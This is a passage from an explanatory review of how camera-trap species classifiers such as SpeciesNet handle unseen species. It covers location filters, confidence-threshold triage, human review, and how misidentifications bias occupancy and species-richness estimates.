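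The 4.3-point gain was measured on the ordinary test images. A separate survey in the Brazilian Amazon was a harder test. Its 1,880 images came from the same area as one of the training collections, but the field team followed a different protocol. When Zampetti and colleagues combined the predictions for each sequence of images, the tool's recall was 83.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.95, which produces more coarse labels, increased recall to 93.3%.

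The tool also confused some animals in the survey with others on its list. It mistook bald uakaris for white-fronted capuchins and woolly monkeys for black spider monkeys, though there were only 8 images of uakaris and 12 of woolly monkeys, all showing just part of the animal. A family label would have been correct for the woolly monkeys, which share a family with spider monkeys, but uakaris and capuchins belong to different families, so the first broader label that fits both is "primate".

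Adding up scores works best when an animal's lookalikes are also its relatives. Zampetti and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always so, because unrelated species can evolve similar bodies. An unseen species that resembles a distant relative may be assigned to the wrong family or labelled only "mammal". Some of SpeciesNet's coarser labels in Fergus's comparison were wrong, so these labels also need some checking.

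### Turning coarse labels back into species

When a tool labels an animal only "mammal", reviewers must still identify the species. Markoff and Galaktionovs, who run the camera-trap platform Animal Detect, built a system to reduce this work. In *Hierarchical Re-Classification* (2025), they tested it on 4,018 images of African savanna animals, in which the detector had drawn 15,031 boxes. SpeciesNet labelled 27% of these boxes "animal" (2,862), "mammal" (288) or "blank" (891).

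The system first looks for birds. If at least three of the classifier's top five labels are birds and their scores add up to 0.3 or more, the system changes the label to "bird". This recovered 761 birds with 96.8% accuracy.

For the other boxes, the system uses SpeciesNet's confident predictions, those scoring at least 0.8, as examples of what each species looks like in that collection. It uses CLIP to turn each crop into features, then trains a small network to move features from the same species closer together and those from different species further apart. The system gives a crop labelled "animal" or "mammal" a more specific name if its features are close enough to the average for one species.

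The system relabelled 456 boxes in this way, 296 of them with a species name. Markoff and Galaktionovs checked all 456 by eye and found 440 correct (96.5%). The bird rule and the relabelling together covered about 30% of the boxes that SpeciesNet had called "animal", "mammal" or "blank". The 96.5% therefore applies to the crops that most resembled a confident example, and is weak evidence of accuracy on the harder ones.

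Relabelling could make the results worse for an unseen species. The system takes its names from labels that SpeciesNet has already given with confidence, so the correct species name isn't among them. Suppose a project has 100 pictures of the rusty-spotted cat, and SpeciesNet confidently labels 10 of them "leopard cat" and the other 90 "mammal". The 10 mistakes become the examples for "leopard cat". Because the other 90 pictures show the same species, they probably lie close to those examples, and the system could rename them all "leopard cat". Their labels would go from vague but correct to wrong, and a reviewer would be less likely to notice that they need checking. The test didn't measure this risk separately.

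### Why a coarser label is a weak sign of a new species

The label "cat family" covers both a rusty-spotted cat and a house cat walking away from the camera at night, so a reviewer can't tell from the label alone which one the picture shows.

Google's figures allow a rough estimate of how hard it would be to find an unseen species among the pictures without a species name. In a season with 10,000 pictures of known species and 20 of an unseen one, 17% of the known-species pictures, or 1,700, would get no species name. Even if the tool gave all 20 pictures of the unseen species a coarser label, they would make up only about one in 86 of the pictures without a species name.

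Many coarse labels from one camera may be more informative than a single one. Hundreds of sharp pictures labelled "marsupial" or "cat family", for example, may mean that the label list lacks a local species. The usual remedy is to train a version of the classifier with a better list. Google's documentation names nine regional classifiers that outside groups had made by June 2026, nearly all by retraining SpeciesNet. Four are for Australia, including one with 212 categories for the state of Victoria.

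### What location filters remove

Google's documentation warns that SpeciesNet may label an animal in England as a kangaroo if the user doesn't specify a country. In 2020, when its classifier covered 732 species, Wildlife Insights reported that its location filter removed at least 15% of the classifier's errors on average. The filter may matter more today because SpeciesNet's list is much longer and includes more implausible names. Such names lowered BioCLIP 2's accuracy in Jeon and colleagues' test.

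The location filter can also help with species missing from the training data. Suppose the classifier gives an infrared picture of a rusty-spotted cat a score of 0.80 for black-footed cat, a species from southern Africa. Because the picture was taken in India, the filter excludes that species and the software returns the safer label "cat family" instead. The filter doesn't remove the wrong name when the classifier mistakes an unseen animal for a local species, as in the daylight picture.

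This protection depends on moving up the taxonomic tree. A simpler filter would delete the excluded name and rescale the remaining scores to add up to 1. If the infrared picture had scored 0.14 for leopard cat and 0.06 for all the other remaining labels combined, rescaling would raise the leopard cat score to 0.14 / 0.20, or 0.70. The picture would then pass a threshold of 0.65 and be labelled a leopard cat on very little evidence.

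Giving a model the location also does not guarantee that it will exclude species not known to live there, as a fixed location filter would. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, describes a general-purpose AI that was told a picture came from Colombia and still named a mammal whose known range excludes the country.

SpeciesNet's filter works by country, and by state within the United States, so it can't exclude an Amazonian species from a camera in southern Brazil, thousands of kilometres away. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* uses finer maps that mark each place as inside or outside a species' range. The paper reports that these maps improve image classification more than existing methods that give each place a probability.

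### When the filter hides a real animal

A yes-or-no filter always rejects a species outside its expected range, but a filter that uses graded probabilities can let it through. Suppose an invasive species arrives in a country, and a clear picture scores 0.95 for that species and 0.03 for a similar local one. A graded filter might multiply the invasive species' score by 0.05 because it is so unlikely there, and leave the local species' score unchanged. The invasive species would still score higher, at 0.048 to 0.03. A yes-or-no filter would multiply its score by zero, however clear the picture. Average accuracy hardly reflects these errors when nearly all the test animals are inside their known ranges.

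Sharma and Zhao recommend using SpeciesNet's filter but warn that it can suppress the correct name of an escaped or introduced animal, and they advise switching it off in such cases. A project would need to expect such an animal to know to do this. Otherwise, it would see a coarser label, which is correct but looks like the label on any unclear picture. The same can happen when a species spreads naturally into a new country or, in the United States, a new state.

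The filter can also be wrong about where animals already live. In *Taxonomy geofence update*, posted on Google's GitHub page for SpeciesNet, the developer agentmorris (2025) describes the first correction to the tool's location rules. It addressed several errors that users had reported and came about nine months after Google released SpeciesNet. Users get corrections only in a new model package, so projects that keep an old version still have its errors.

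These reports show that wrong exclusions happen, but not how often. Users can report only the errors they notice, and neither Google's documentation nor the Wildlife Insights announcement gives a rate of wrong exclusions to compare with the 15% of errors that the filter removed.

Projects can recover some of the species names that the location filter removes. SpeciesNet's main script saves the classifier's top five unfiltered labels alongside the final answer. A project watching for invasive species could review only the pictures in which an excluded species scored above, say, 0.9. That would catch a species on the classifier's list that appears outside its known range, and perhaps an unlisted species that resembles an excluded one. The MegaDetector script, which Google recommends for pictures with several species, omits the unfiltered labels unless the user requests them.

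## Trials that send uncertain images to people

One way to triage images is to accept the labels that score above a threshold and send the other images to people. This works well when the accepted labels are correct, but it finds an unseen species only if the species' images score below the threshold and the person reviewing them recognises the animal.

### Thresholds and active learning on Snapshot Serengeti

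An early test used images from Snapshot Serengeti, a survey with 225 cameras in Tanzania. Volunteers had labelled the survey's 3.2 million images, and a comparison with expert labels put their accuracy at 96.6%. Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how many images neural networks could label without falling below that accuracy (*Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, 2017).

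Three quarters of the images were empty, and one network separated these from the animal images without human help. For the animal images, the researchers averaged the predictions of nine networks. At a confidence threshold of 0.43, the software could classify 97.2% of these images with 96.6% accuracy. In total, 99.3% of the images (75% + 0.972 × 25%) needed no human label, which the researchers estimated would save more than 17,000 hours of work.

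Most of that saving comes from the empty pictures. These had no expert labels, so the researchers assumed that volunteers were 96.6% accurate on them too. Every animal in the test also belonged to one of the 48 categories used in training. Where unseen species are likely, a threshold of 0.43 would be far too low, since the boar that scored 0.94 as a badger would pass it.

In active learning, the software chooses which images people label, so the classifier learns as much as possible from each label. Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Active Learning System for Species Identification and Counting*, built such a system for projects that start with no labels of their own. A person labels 1,000 random images, the software trains on them and picks 100 more for the person to label, and the cycle repeats. With about 14,100 labels, the system matched the 90.9% accuracy of a network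 trained on the whole labelled collection.

Before any labelling, a detector set aside every picture in which it was less than 90% confident that there was an animal. These included 133,769 pictures that did contain animals, or 16% of all the pictures with animals, and neither the person nor the classifier would have seen them. The system also chose images for their value in training, but the researchers didn't measure how often its choices would include a species that nobody had labelled yet.

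### How the Gorongosa system learns new species

Miao and colleagues combined triage with retraining and tested whether the combined system could handle new species. Their 630,544 images came from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park between 2016 and 2019. The images fell into 55 categories, including "ghost" for an empty picture and "setup" for a person adjusting the camera.

The researchers set aside the 14 smallest categories as "unknown". To imitate two seasons of fieldwork, they randomly divided the images from the other 41 categories into two groups. The first group contained only the 26 most common categories and the second contained all 41, so 15 categories were new in the second round. The system then worked as follows:

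1. A network trained on the 26 categories in the first group.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on images from the 14 left-out categories, so that unfamiliar animals would get low scores.
3. The network labelled the second group. The system accepted labels that scored above a threshold, and people labelled the other images, adding the new categories as they found them.
4. The network retrained on the human labels and the accepted machine labels together.
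5. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the 14 left-out categories.

The fine-tuning in steps 2 and 5 uses the energy score S from the benchmark tests, which is high when the logits are large. It adds a penalty for each known image that scores below a target a, and for each unknown image that scores above a lower target b:

penalty for a known image = [max(0, a − S)]²

penalty for an unknown image = [max(0, S − b)]²

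In the earlier example, the deer had an energy score of 6.01 and the boar 4.07. With targets of 6 for known animals and 2 for unknown ones, the deer gets no penalty and the boar gets (4.07 − 2)² = 4.28. Training reduces this penalty by shrinking the boar's logits. Meanwhile, the network keeps training on the ordinary classification task so that it can still identify deer.

As on the moth benchmark, the gain probably depends on how closely the extra pictures resemble the unseen animals that arrive later.

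Each camera could supply both training and test images. Miao and colleagues justify this by saying that long-term projects usually keep their cameras in place. Their results therefore apply to a project that continues at the same sites, and probably overstate how well the system would work at new ones. They also split the images into two "seasons" at random rather than by date, so both contain the same weather and vegetation.

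### How many unfamiliar animals it flagged

The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the novel detection rate, but some of the "unknown" images used to calculate it show listed species, as explained below.

| Test images | Unknown animals | Score | Labels accepted | Accepted labels correct | Unknown images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, validation | 14 left-out categories | Softmax | 80.9 | 91.5 | 59.3 |
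| First round, validation | 14 left-out categories | Energy | 79.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Second round, before retraining | 15 new categories | Energy | 78.7 | 92.4 | 75.7 |
| Second round, after retraining | 14 left-out categories | Softmax | 71.2 | 90.1 | 70.5 |
| Second round, after retraining | 14 left-out categories | Energy | 72.2 | 90.2 | 82.6 |
| Later field images | Wild dog and leopard | Energy | 78.7 | 88.6 | 83 (24 of 29) |

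The unknown images in the test that gave 90.1%, against softmax's 59.3%, came from the same 14 categories that the researchers had used for fine-tuning. The network had therefore trained on other pictures of the animals it was supposed to find unfamiliar. The two methods also differed in both the score they used and the training they received. On the moth benchmark, the energy score without fine-tuning did worse than softmax at rejecting local moths, so the extra training probably accounts for most of the gain at Gorongosa.

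The 14 categories also include vague labels such as "unknown antelope", which volunteers used when they couldn't identify an animal. Many of those pictures must show listed species in poor light or half out of the frame. The network labelled one of them "hartebeest" with high confidence and experts agreed, but the test would count that as a failure to flag an unknown animal. The measure therefore combines how well the network detects new species with how well it detects bad pictures.

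The 75.7% rate is the best estimate for a new species, because the network had no training images from those 15 categories. The rate varied widely among the categories. By the study's counts of human labels, the system flagged 157 of 165 slender mongoose images and 79 of 84 white-tailed mongoose images, but only 128 of 235 aardvark images and 48 of 99 samango monkey images. The network may have classified samangos as vervet monkeys, which were already among its categories. It is less clear how it classified the unflagged aardvark images.

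In the later field images, the system flagged 20 of 24 pictures of African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced to the park, and 4 of 5 pictures of leopards, which had returned by themselves. These are real arrivals, but the samples are small. The cameras take two pictures per trigger, so the 24 wild dog pictures could come from as few as 12 encounters. Miao and colleagues don't explain how they found the five unflagged pictures in a collection that nobody had fully labelled. If they missed others, the true flagging rate was lower.

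A project can learn that wild dogs are back from a single flagged picture, provided a reviewer recognises the animal. If the system flags 75.7% of encounters with a species, and the encounters are independent, two encounters give a 94% chance of at least one flag. For a species as hard to flag as the samango monkey, two encounters give a 73% chance. Triage is therefore better for detecting a species than for counting it, and it is least reliable when an animal passes a camera only once.

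### The field trial in numbers

The field images came from the same camera sites as the earlier images. Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted labels and agreed with 88.6% of them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Whole collection | 623,333 |
| Accepted automatically | about 490,600 |
| Accepted with a wrong label | about 56,000 |
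| Flagged for people | about 132,800 |
| Flagged, showing a wild dog or leopard | 24 |
| Accepted, showing a wild dog or leopard | 5 |

A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the number of wrong labels is probably between 46,000 and 66,000. Even if reviewers labelled every flagged image correctly, only about 91% of the labels in the whole collection would be right.

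A project can reduce errors by sending more images to people. Fabian, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images*, measured the effect in Colombia with a system that had no training images from the region. One model described the animal in words, and a language model compared that description with written accounts of each kind of animal on a list to find a match. The system repeated this several times per picture and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence score. It identified about 70% of all pictures correctly. When the least certain 30% went to people, its accuracy on the rest was more than 85%.

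Reviewing the flagged Gorongosa images would take one expert about 27 working days, compared with 125 for the whole collection, based on Miao and colleagues' estimate of 200 working days per million images. The expert would review about 5,000 images a day and, on average, see a wild dog or leopard less than once a day.

Only about one in 5,500 flagged images showed a new species, either wild dog or leopard. In the second round of the experiment it was about one in 16, because the 15 new categories were much more common there, so the experiment gives little idea of how monotonous the real task is. Most flagged images show familiar animals in the dark, behind grass or at the edge of the frame. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time would still mislabel about 1,300 flagged images, more than 50 times the number of wild dog and leopard pictures.

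Finding the new species adds almost no work for the project. People have to label the flagged images anyway, because the classifier can't be trusted to name the ordinary animals in them.

### What a random audit can find

Miao and colleagues recommend that experts regularly check random samples of accepted labels. This is a good way to monitor overall accuracy. A sample of 1,000 labels would clearly show a drop from 88.6% to 80%.

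Random checks are almost useless for finding missed species. Five of the 490,600 accepted images showed a wild dog or leopard, so a sample of 1,000 would contain, on average,

1,000 × 5 / 490,600 = 0.01

of them. About 99 audits in 100 would include none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would have to check about 221,000 images, or 45% of those accepted, which would cancel nearly half of the labour saved.

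Checking the accepted images in order of score, starting just above the threshold, would be quicker if the missed animals are there. But Miao and colleagues don't give the scores of the five missed pictures, and some unseen animals score very high, so this might not work either.

A random sample also contains few images of uncommon species on the list. Empty pictures, waterbuck, warthogs and baboons made up two thirds of the second-round training images, while the serval, a small spotted cat, appeared in 41 of about 106,000. A sample of 1,000 with the same mix would contain 0.4 serval images on average. The accepted labels can also be less reliable for uncommon animals. Among confident predictions, accuracy was 91.3% for waterbuck but 61.1% for banded mongooses.

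Reviewers could instead check a fixed number of images for each label, such as 50. This would reveal that a label like "banded mongoose" is often wrong, but it wouldn't reliably find wild dogs, because the few the system missed could be anywhere among the thousands of images under a common label.

### Retraining on accepted labels

The accepted labels also become training data. If Miao and colleagues' system retrained on the field images, it would use about 490,600 machine labels and 132,800 human ones, and about 56,000 of the machine labels would be wrong. The classifier was already confident in those wrong labels, so training on them could make it more confident in the same mistakes.

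The system can later correct some of the mistakes it didn't flag. It retrains in three rounds, and at the start of each round the newest version of the network replaces the machine labels. Before retraining, the network had mislabelled 107 of the 235 aardvark images without flagging them. Once it had learned from the 128 aardvark images that people labelled, it could correct the other 107.

The results suggest that this works fairly well. On the 15 new categories, the retrained network averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way on human labels for every image. Some of that difference may come from a technique that only Miao and colleagues' system used, which helps the network recognise rare animals by borrowing features from common ones.

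The remedy works only if people have labelled some images of the species. If the system never flags images of a species for review, nobody adds that species to the list, and each round of retraining teaches the network to classify it as something else.

The new system was less accurate on common animals. Its average accuracy over all 41 categories was 77.2%, against 75.8% with full human labelling, but that average gives every category equal weight. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten largest categories, including from 84.5% to 72.3% for bushbuck and from 87.4% to 79.7% for warthogs. Across those ten categories, which hold 90% of the images, accuracy weighted by number of training images fell from about 89% to 82%. Wrong machine labels or the technique for rare animals could have caused the drop, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

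Retraining also changes the scale of the scores. Miao and colleagues set the energy threshold at 13.7 in the first round and 6.7 in the second, though they also changed other settings between rounds. A project would have to choose a new threshold after each update, ideally using test images of species that the new version hasn't trained on.

### When people see every image

Snapshot Serengeti later adopted a more cautious system, in which volunteers look at every picture but fewer look at each one. Previously, as many as 20 volunteers had looked at each picture. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes the rules. If the classifier labels a picture "empty" and two volunteers agree, the label stands. If it labels a picture "wildebeest" with a confidence of 0.8, the first five volunteers must confirm the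 label. Most other species need ten or more votes, and researchers settle the pictures that still have no majority after 15.

The new rules halved the time needed to classify the images. To measure accuracy, experts labelled 5,314 bursts of one to three pictures. The classifier alone was wrong on 34.9% of them, and the classifier and volunteers together were wrong on 8.7%. The classifier's error rate was much higher than it would normally be in a project because the sample deliberately included every available record of rare species. On ordinary test images, its error rate was 10.6%.

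The rare species are the most useful part of this test because the classifier had hardly trained on some of them. It had four training images of caracals, which are tawny cats with long ear tufts. It misidentified 24 of 29 caracals, most often as lions. With volunteers, only one of the 29 was misidentified. People could compare the ears and tail with example pictures, and didn't need thousands of examples to learn the difference. Huebner and colleagues don't report how confident the classifier was in its caracal mistakes, so it isn't clear how many a confidence threshold would have sent to a person.

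Volunteers improved the results for 42 of the 44 species and made them worse for two. For Thomson's gazelle, the error rate rose from 7.2% to 9.5%, because volunteers confused it with Grant's gazelle and impala. For the aardwolf, a small relative of the hyenas, the rate rose from 37.2% to 44.6%. So many volunteers chose "striped hyena" that it often won the vote. Huebner and colleagues suspect that volunteers were hoping to see a striped hyena.

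Reviewer errors of this size would also undermine triage. If a system flags 75.7% of the pictures of a new species, and reviewers identify it as poorly as the volunteers identified aardwolves (55.4% correct), only 42% of the pictures end up with the right name (0.757 × 0.554). Voting doesn't solve the problem when most people make the same mistake. Huebner and colleagues advise researchers to check any picture on which fewer than 60% of volunteers agree, and to check known lookalikes even when volunteers agree.

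The reviewer's experience matters too. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera‐trap data*, compared registered volunteers, anonymous members of the public and a classifier. The consensus of registered volunteers was 97% accurate, the classifier 78% and the anonymous consensus 71%. Combining registered volunteers with the classifier gave 96%, so the classifier did not improve the accuracy of experienced volunteers. But when anonymous users and the classifier gave the same answer, it was right 98% of the time.

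Two fairly unreliable sources can be reliable when they agree, provided that they tend to make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, the anonymous users and the classifier would both be right on 55% of the pictures (0.71 × 0.78). A project could accept roughly that share and send most of the rest to experts. Agreement gives less protection against species missing from the training data. A classifier without wild boar on its list might label one a badger, and a passer-by who has never seen a boar might do the same.

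These trials haven't isolated another risk, that people might accept a wrong suggestion from the software when they would have got the answer right by themselves. Norouzzadeh and colleagues warned of this in their 2017 study. Huebner and colleagues advise projects to tell volunteers that they are correcting machine labels, so that they don't become complacent.

### Animals that the software calls empty

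Triage can't send a picture to a reviewer if the software has already discarded it. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) show how serious this can be in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*. They tested Conservation AI's model for British mammals on 234 records of hedgehogs, foxes and badgers, mostly taken at night in private gardens.

At a threshold of 0.85, the model found only 15% of the hedgehogs. After training on another 2,341 images, it found 38%, and it missed most of the others completely rather than misnaming them. Every "hedgehog" label it gave was right, both before and after retraining, so an audit of the accepted labels would not have revealed the missed hedgehogs.

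Hitchcock and colleagues propose a three-step workflow. MegaDetector first removes empty pictures, with a low threshold so that it discards few animals. Conservation AI then identifies the animals, with a high threshold so that it makes few wrong identifications. Finally, people check the uncertain pictures from both steps, as well as every picture that MegaDetector kept but Conservation AI labelled blank. Checking this second group would recover most of the missed hedgehogs, as long as MegaDetector had detected them.

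The researchers designed the workflow from these results but did not test it as a whole, so there are no figures for its accuracy or the labour it saves. They estimated that labelling all 850,870 images in their collection by hand would take 756 hours, or about 95 working days, and that running the model alone would take 38 hours of computer time. The workflow would fall somewhere in between. With the retrained model and a threshold of 0.85, people would still have to label about 62% of the hedgehogs and 45% of the foxes. Every species in the test was on the model's list. If the model confidently misidentified a species that was not on its list, the error would pass all three steps.

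Mononen, Hardwick and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the first step, deciding whether a sequence of pictures contains an animal, a person or nothing. Their system compares the pictures, masks everything that hasn't moved, and gives the rest to an ensemble of networks that classifies the sequence. Active learning selects the sequences that people label for training. They report that the system also worked well with backgrounds and species missing from the training data.

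That is plausible because the system, like MegaDetector, doesn't have to name the species, and an unfamiliar mammal moves much like a familiar one. A classifier or a person would still have to recognise the animal as new.

### What triage is worth

Every trial that measured labour savings found large ones. At Gorongosa, accepting 78.7% of the labels would save about 98 working days on one collection. *Confidence Thresholds* (Anschau, Denman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without triage, three people took about two weeks to review the software's output for 118,663 images from King Island, Tasmania, even though they were looking only for wallabies and their relatives.

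Full review also takes time that a project may not have. Anschau and colleagues cite a review of Australian camera-trap studies in which the median delay between the end of data collection and publication was two to three years. A system that flags three quarters of its pictures within days could be much more useful to a project trying to catch an invasive species early than perfect labels years later.

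The remaining errors may not matter much for some purposes. Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports that, for most species, ecological models built from fully automatic labels closely matched those built from experts' labels. Anschau and colleagues also got a similar estimate of animal numbers when they used unchecked labels that scored above 0.75.

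Human labels also contain errors. When experts at Gorongosa re-examined pictures where the network's confident predictions differed from the volunteers' labels, they mostly judged the network correct. In one picture that volunteers had labelled "unknown", it had correctly identified an elephant from its trunk and one leg. Another, labelled "warthog", contained no warthog, but the network had identified a vervet monkey in the corner. Some of the errors counted against the classifier in the experiment were therefore mistakes in the human labels. The 88.6% from the field trial doesn't have this problem, because experts checked those pictures.

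## Studies of whether errors change ecological conclusions

Triage at Gorongosa left about 56,000 wrong labels among those the system accepted. How much these errors matter depends on how ecologists use the labels. They usually want to know how many species live in a forest, where each one lives and when it is active, rather than what is in a particular picture. Several research teams have therefore run the same analysis on a classifier's labels and on experts' labels to see whether the conclusions differ.

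### What the studies compare

Most of the studies use one or more of three measures. Species richness is the number of species recorded at a site. A daily activity pattern is a curve showing how active a species is at each hour of the day, and researchers estimate it from the times of the species' photographs. Occupancy is the probability that a species uses a site.

Estimating occupancy takes a statistical model, because a camera can miss an animal that lives nearby. Ecologists divide a survey into periods, such as three periods of ten days, and note whether each camera detected the species at least once in each period. Suppose a species uses a share ψ of the sites, and a camera at one of those sites has a chance p of detecting it in any one period. The chance that a camera detects it only in the second period is

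P(no, yes, no) = ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

and the chance that a camera never detects it is

P(no, no, no) = ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

where the last term covers the sites that the species doesn't use. If p is 0.5, cameras miss the species in all three periods at 12.5% of the sites it uses. So if 70 out of 100 cameras detect it, the model estimates occupancy at 70 / 87.5, or 80%.

The standard model corrects for missed animals but assumes that every detection is real. A classifier that misidentifies animals violates that assumption.

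### Good results for well-photographed species

Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data labelled by a machine learning model*. They trained a classifier on 26 species or groups of Central African forest mammals and birds, then ran it on 23,868 images from 227 cameras in Gabon that had supplied no training images. Its top label was correct for 78% of the images.

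The classifier still estimated species richness well. For each extra species the experts recorded at a camera, the classifier recorded 0.93 extra species on average. When the researchers discarded labels with confidence below 0.9, this fell to 0.75 because the threshold removed real species as well as false ones.

Species richness can look more accurate than the labels behind it, because missed species and falsely reported ones can cancel out in the count. If a camera photographs ten species, and the classifier misses two of them and reports two that aren't there, richness is still ten. Both kinds of error occurred in Gabon. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier found only 5% of the crested guineafowl images, and only 11% of the images it labelled "bird" belonged in that category.

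Whytock and colleagues compared activity patterns and occupancy for four species of conservation interest. With thresholds above 0.7, activity patterns from the two sets of labels did not differ significantly for any of the four species. Occupancy estimates agreed for three. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between sites in one set of estimates that the other set accounts for. The recall and precision figures use a threshold of 0.7, and the occupancy comparison uses 0.9.

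| Species | Recall | Precision | R² for occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| African golden cat | 78.0% | 96.0% | 0.82 |
| Leopard | 96.0% | 92.8% | 0.91 |
| Forest elephant | 98.4% | 91.9% | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 88.4% | 83.5% | 0.10 |

Whytock and colleagues suggest that the classifier's chimpanzee estimates did not match the expert estimates because it missed too many chimpanzees. Some evidence supports this, as the estimates agreed much better when the researchers also removed the discarded images from the expert data. But the classifier missed an even larger share of golden cats, and their occupancy estimates still matched. Chimpanzees had the lowest precision of the four species, so images wrongly labelled as chimpanzees may explain much of the mismatch.

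A larger test in 2026 used SpeciesNet with no human review. The team, led by Daniel Thornton of Washington State University, included one of SpeciesNet's developers. They modelled where species live in Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, using about 3.8 million images from 1,227 cameras, according to AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*. Washington State University reports that the conclusions about where animals occur and which environmental factors matter agreed with the experts' in roughly 85–90% of cases. Processing took about a week instead of the usual six or seven months.

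The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, describes the relationships with gradients such as elevation as remarkably similar for most mammals. This strongly supports using automatic labels in a common type of analysis, since the team used a general classifier rather than one built for these sites. However, two analyses can also agree because neither finds a clear effect, and the overall percentage doesn't show how often that happened.

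### Why false detections do more harm than missed animals

An occupancy model needs only one correct detection of a species per period. Suppose deer pass a camera five times in a ten-day period and the classifier recognises 80% of them. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that it misses all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. An animal that passes only once per period is more likely to be missed, but over three periods the probability of missing it every time is still less than 1% (0.2³). The model also allows for periods in which a species was present but not detected.

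False detections don't average out in the same way. Suppose a survey has 100 cameras, and each takes 200 pictures of other animals in each of three periods. The classifier wrongly labels one in 1,000 of these as a deer and another one in 1,000 as a hare. Over the survey, the chance that a camera gets at least one false hare is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 0.45

and the chance of at least one false deer is the same. Deer really use 95 of the sites and hares use 5, and the classifier detects both in every period wherever they live.

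| | Deer | Hares |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the species really uses | 95 | 5 |
| Unused sites with a false detection | 2 | 43 |
| Sites with any detection | 97 | 48 |
| Occupancy estimated by the standard model | 97% | 71% |

The error rate is the same for both species, but false deer can add at most five sites, while false hares can add 95. The model then inflates the hare estimate further. Most of the false hares appear in only one of the three periods, as they would if hares were hard to detect, so the model estimates that hares also live at many sites where no camera recorded them. Real mistakes would affect fewer sites because they are more clustered, as when one odd-looking stump produces dozens of false hares at a single camera.

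*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) found a bias of this kind in Doñana National Park in Spain. The study used 51,588 expert-labelled images from 35 cameras to compare labels from volunteers on the website Zooniverse, an EfficientNet network that the team had trained mostly on local images, and the European classifier DeepFaune. The table shows the median occupancy estimate across the park.

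| Labels | Deer | Badger | Rabbits and hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Volunteers | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DeepFaune | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Deer used almost every site, and every method estimated their occupancy accurately. Rabbits and hares used few sites, and DeepFaune's labels tripled their estimated occupancy. EfficientNet recognised a larger share of the rabbit and hare images than the volunteers did, but it also mislabelled other images as rabbits or hares more often, and its occupancy estimate was much further from the experts'. Classification errors can also lower occupancy estimates, as they did for badgers.

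Santoro and colleagues then simulated surveys in which they varied precision and recall separately, each between 50% and 100%. Precision affected the error in the occupancy estimates far more than recall did. Its coefficient was about 23 times that of recall in the statistical model they fitted to the results. As in the hare example, they explain that a later picture can make up for a missed animal, but one false identification makes the whole period count as a detection.

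Low precision also caused higher detection rates to increase mapping error in simulations. Ecologists normally rely on the opposite effect, since a species that is easier to detect should be easier to map. At a precision of 50%, half of all detections are false, so an increase from 20 to 100 real detections brings the same increase in false ones, which can spread over many more sites the species doesn't use.

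### No single threshold suits every project

Raising the confidence threshold removes false detections, but the best value varies from project to project. In *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI*, Appel, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for 37 kinds of animal in Malawi's Nkhotakota reserve and compared estimates of species richness at 158 camera sites before and after people checked its labels. The checked labels gave an average of ten species per site. The classifier overestimated richness by about nine species per site at a threshold of 0.25 and underestimated it by about half a species at 0.95.

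The excess came partly from empty images, in which the tool identified branches and rocks as additional species. Only 3% of the training images were empty, and at the lowest threshold about half of the images in which the tool reported an animal contained no animal.

The classifier in Gabon gave its best richness slope with no threshold, so a project can't copy a threshold from another study and needs some expert labels of its own to check whether its richness estimates are too high or too low. The Malawian figures may make the tool look slightly better than it is. Reviewers checked the animals the tool reported but only a sample of the images it labelled empty, so an animal the tool missed could be absent from both the tool's count and the reviewers' count.

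### Rare species and lookalikes

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, tested how inaccurate a classifier can get before the ecological results change. They used 82,300 labelled images of 47 species or groups from the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 40,308 images of 29 species or groups from around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They trained classifiers on these images and deliberately lowered the classifiers' accuracy by mislabelling up to half of the training images or removing up to 99% of them. All the analyses used only labels with a confidence of at least 70%.

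The classifiers' estimates of species richness stayed close to the experts' count when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong, or when half of the training data was removed. With more wrong labels or less data, the classifiers underestimated richness. The choice of network made little difference.

Results for single species were less reliable. In Kenya, the researchers estimated how each species' occupancy changed with distance from settlements, farms and other human infrastructure. Expert labels showed that elephants, zebras and two antelopes, eland and topi, were more likely to use sites further away. The classifiers' labels consistently showed the same pattern for elephants and zebras, but not for topi, and they did not reveal the effect for eland.

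For Grant's gazelle, expert labels showed no clear effect, but many of the classifiers' labels did. The false effect matched that of Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar and had about ten times as many training images (5,580 against 543). Mislabelling a small share of a common species can add many false records to a rarer one. If the images to be classified had the same mix and the classifier mislabelled 5% of the Thomson's gazelles as Grant's, that would add 279 false images to the 543 real ones. About a third of the images labelled "Grant's gazelle" would then show Thomson's gazelles.

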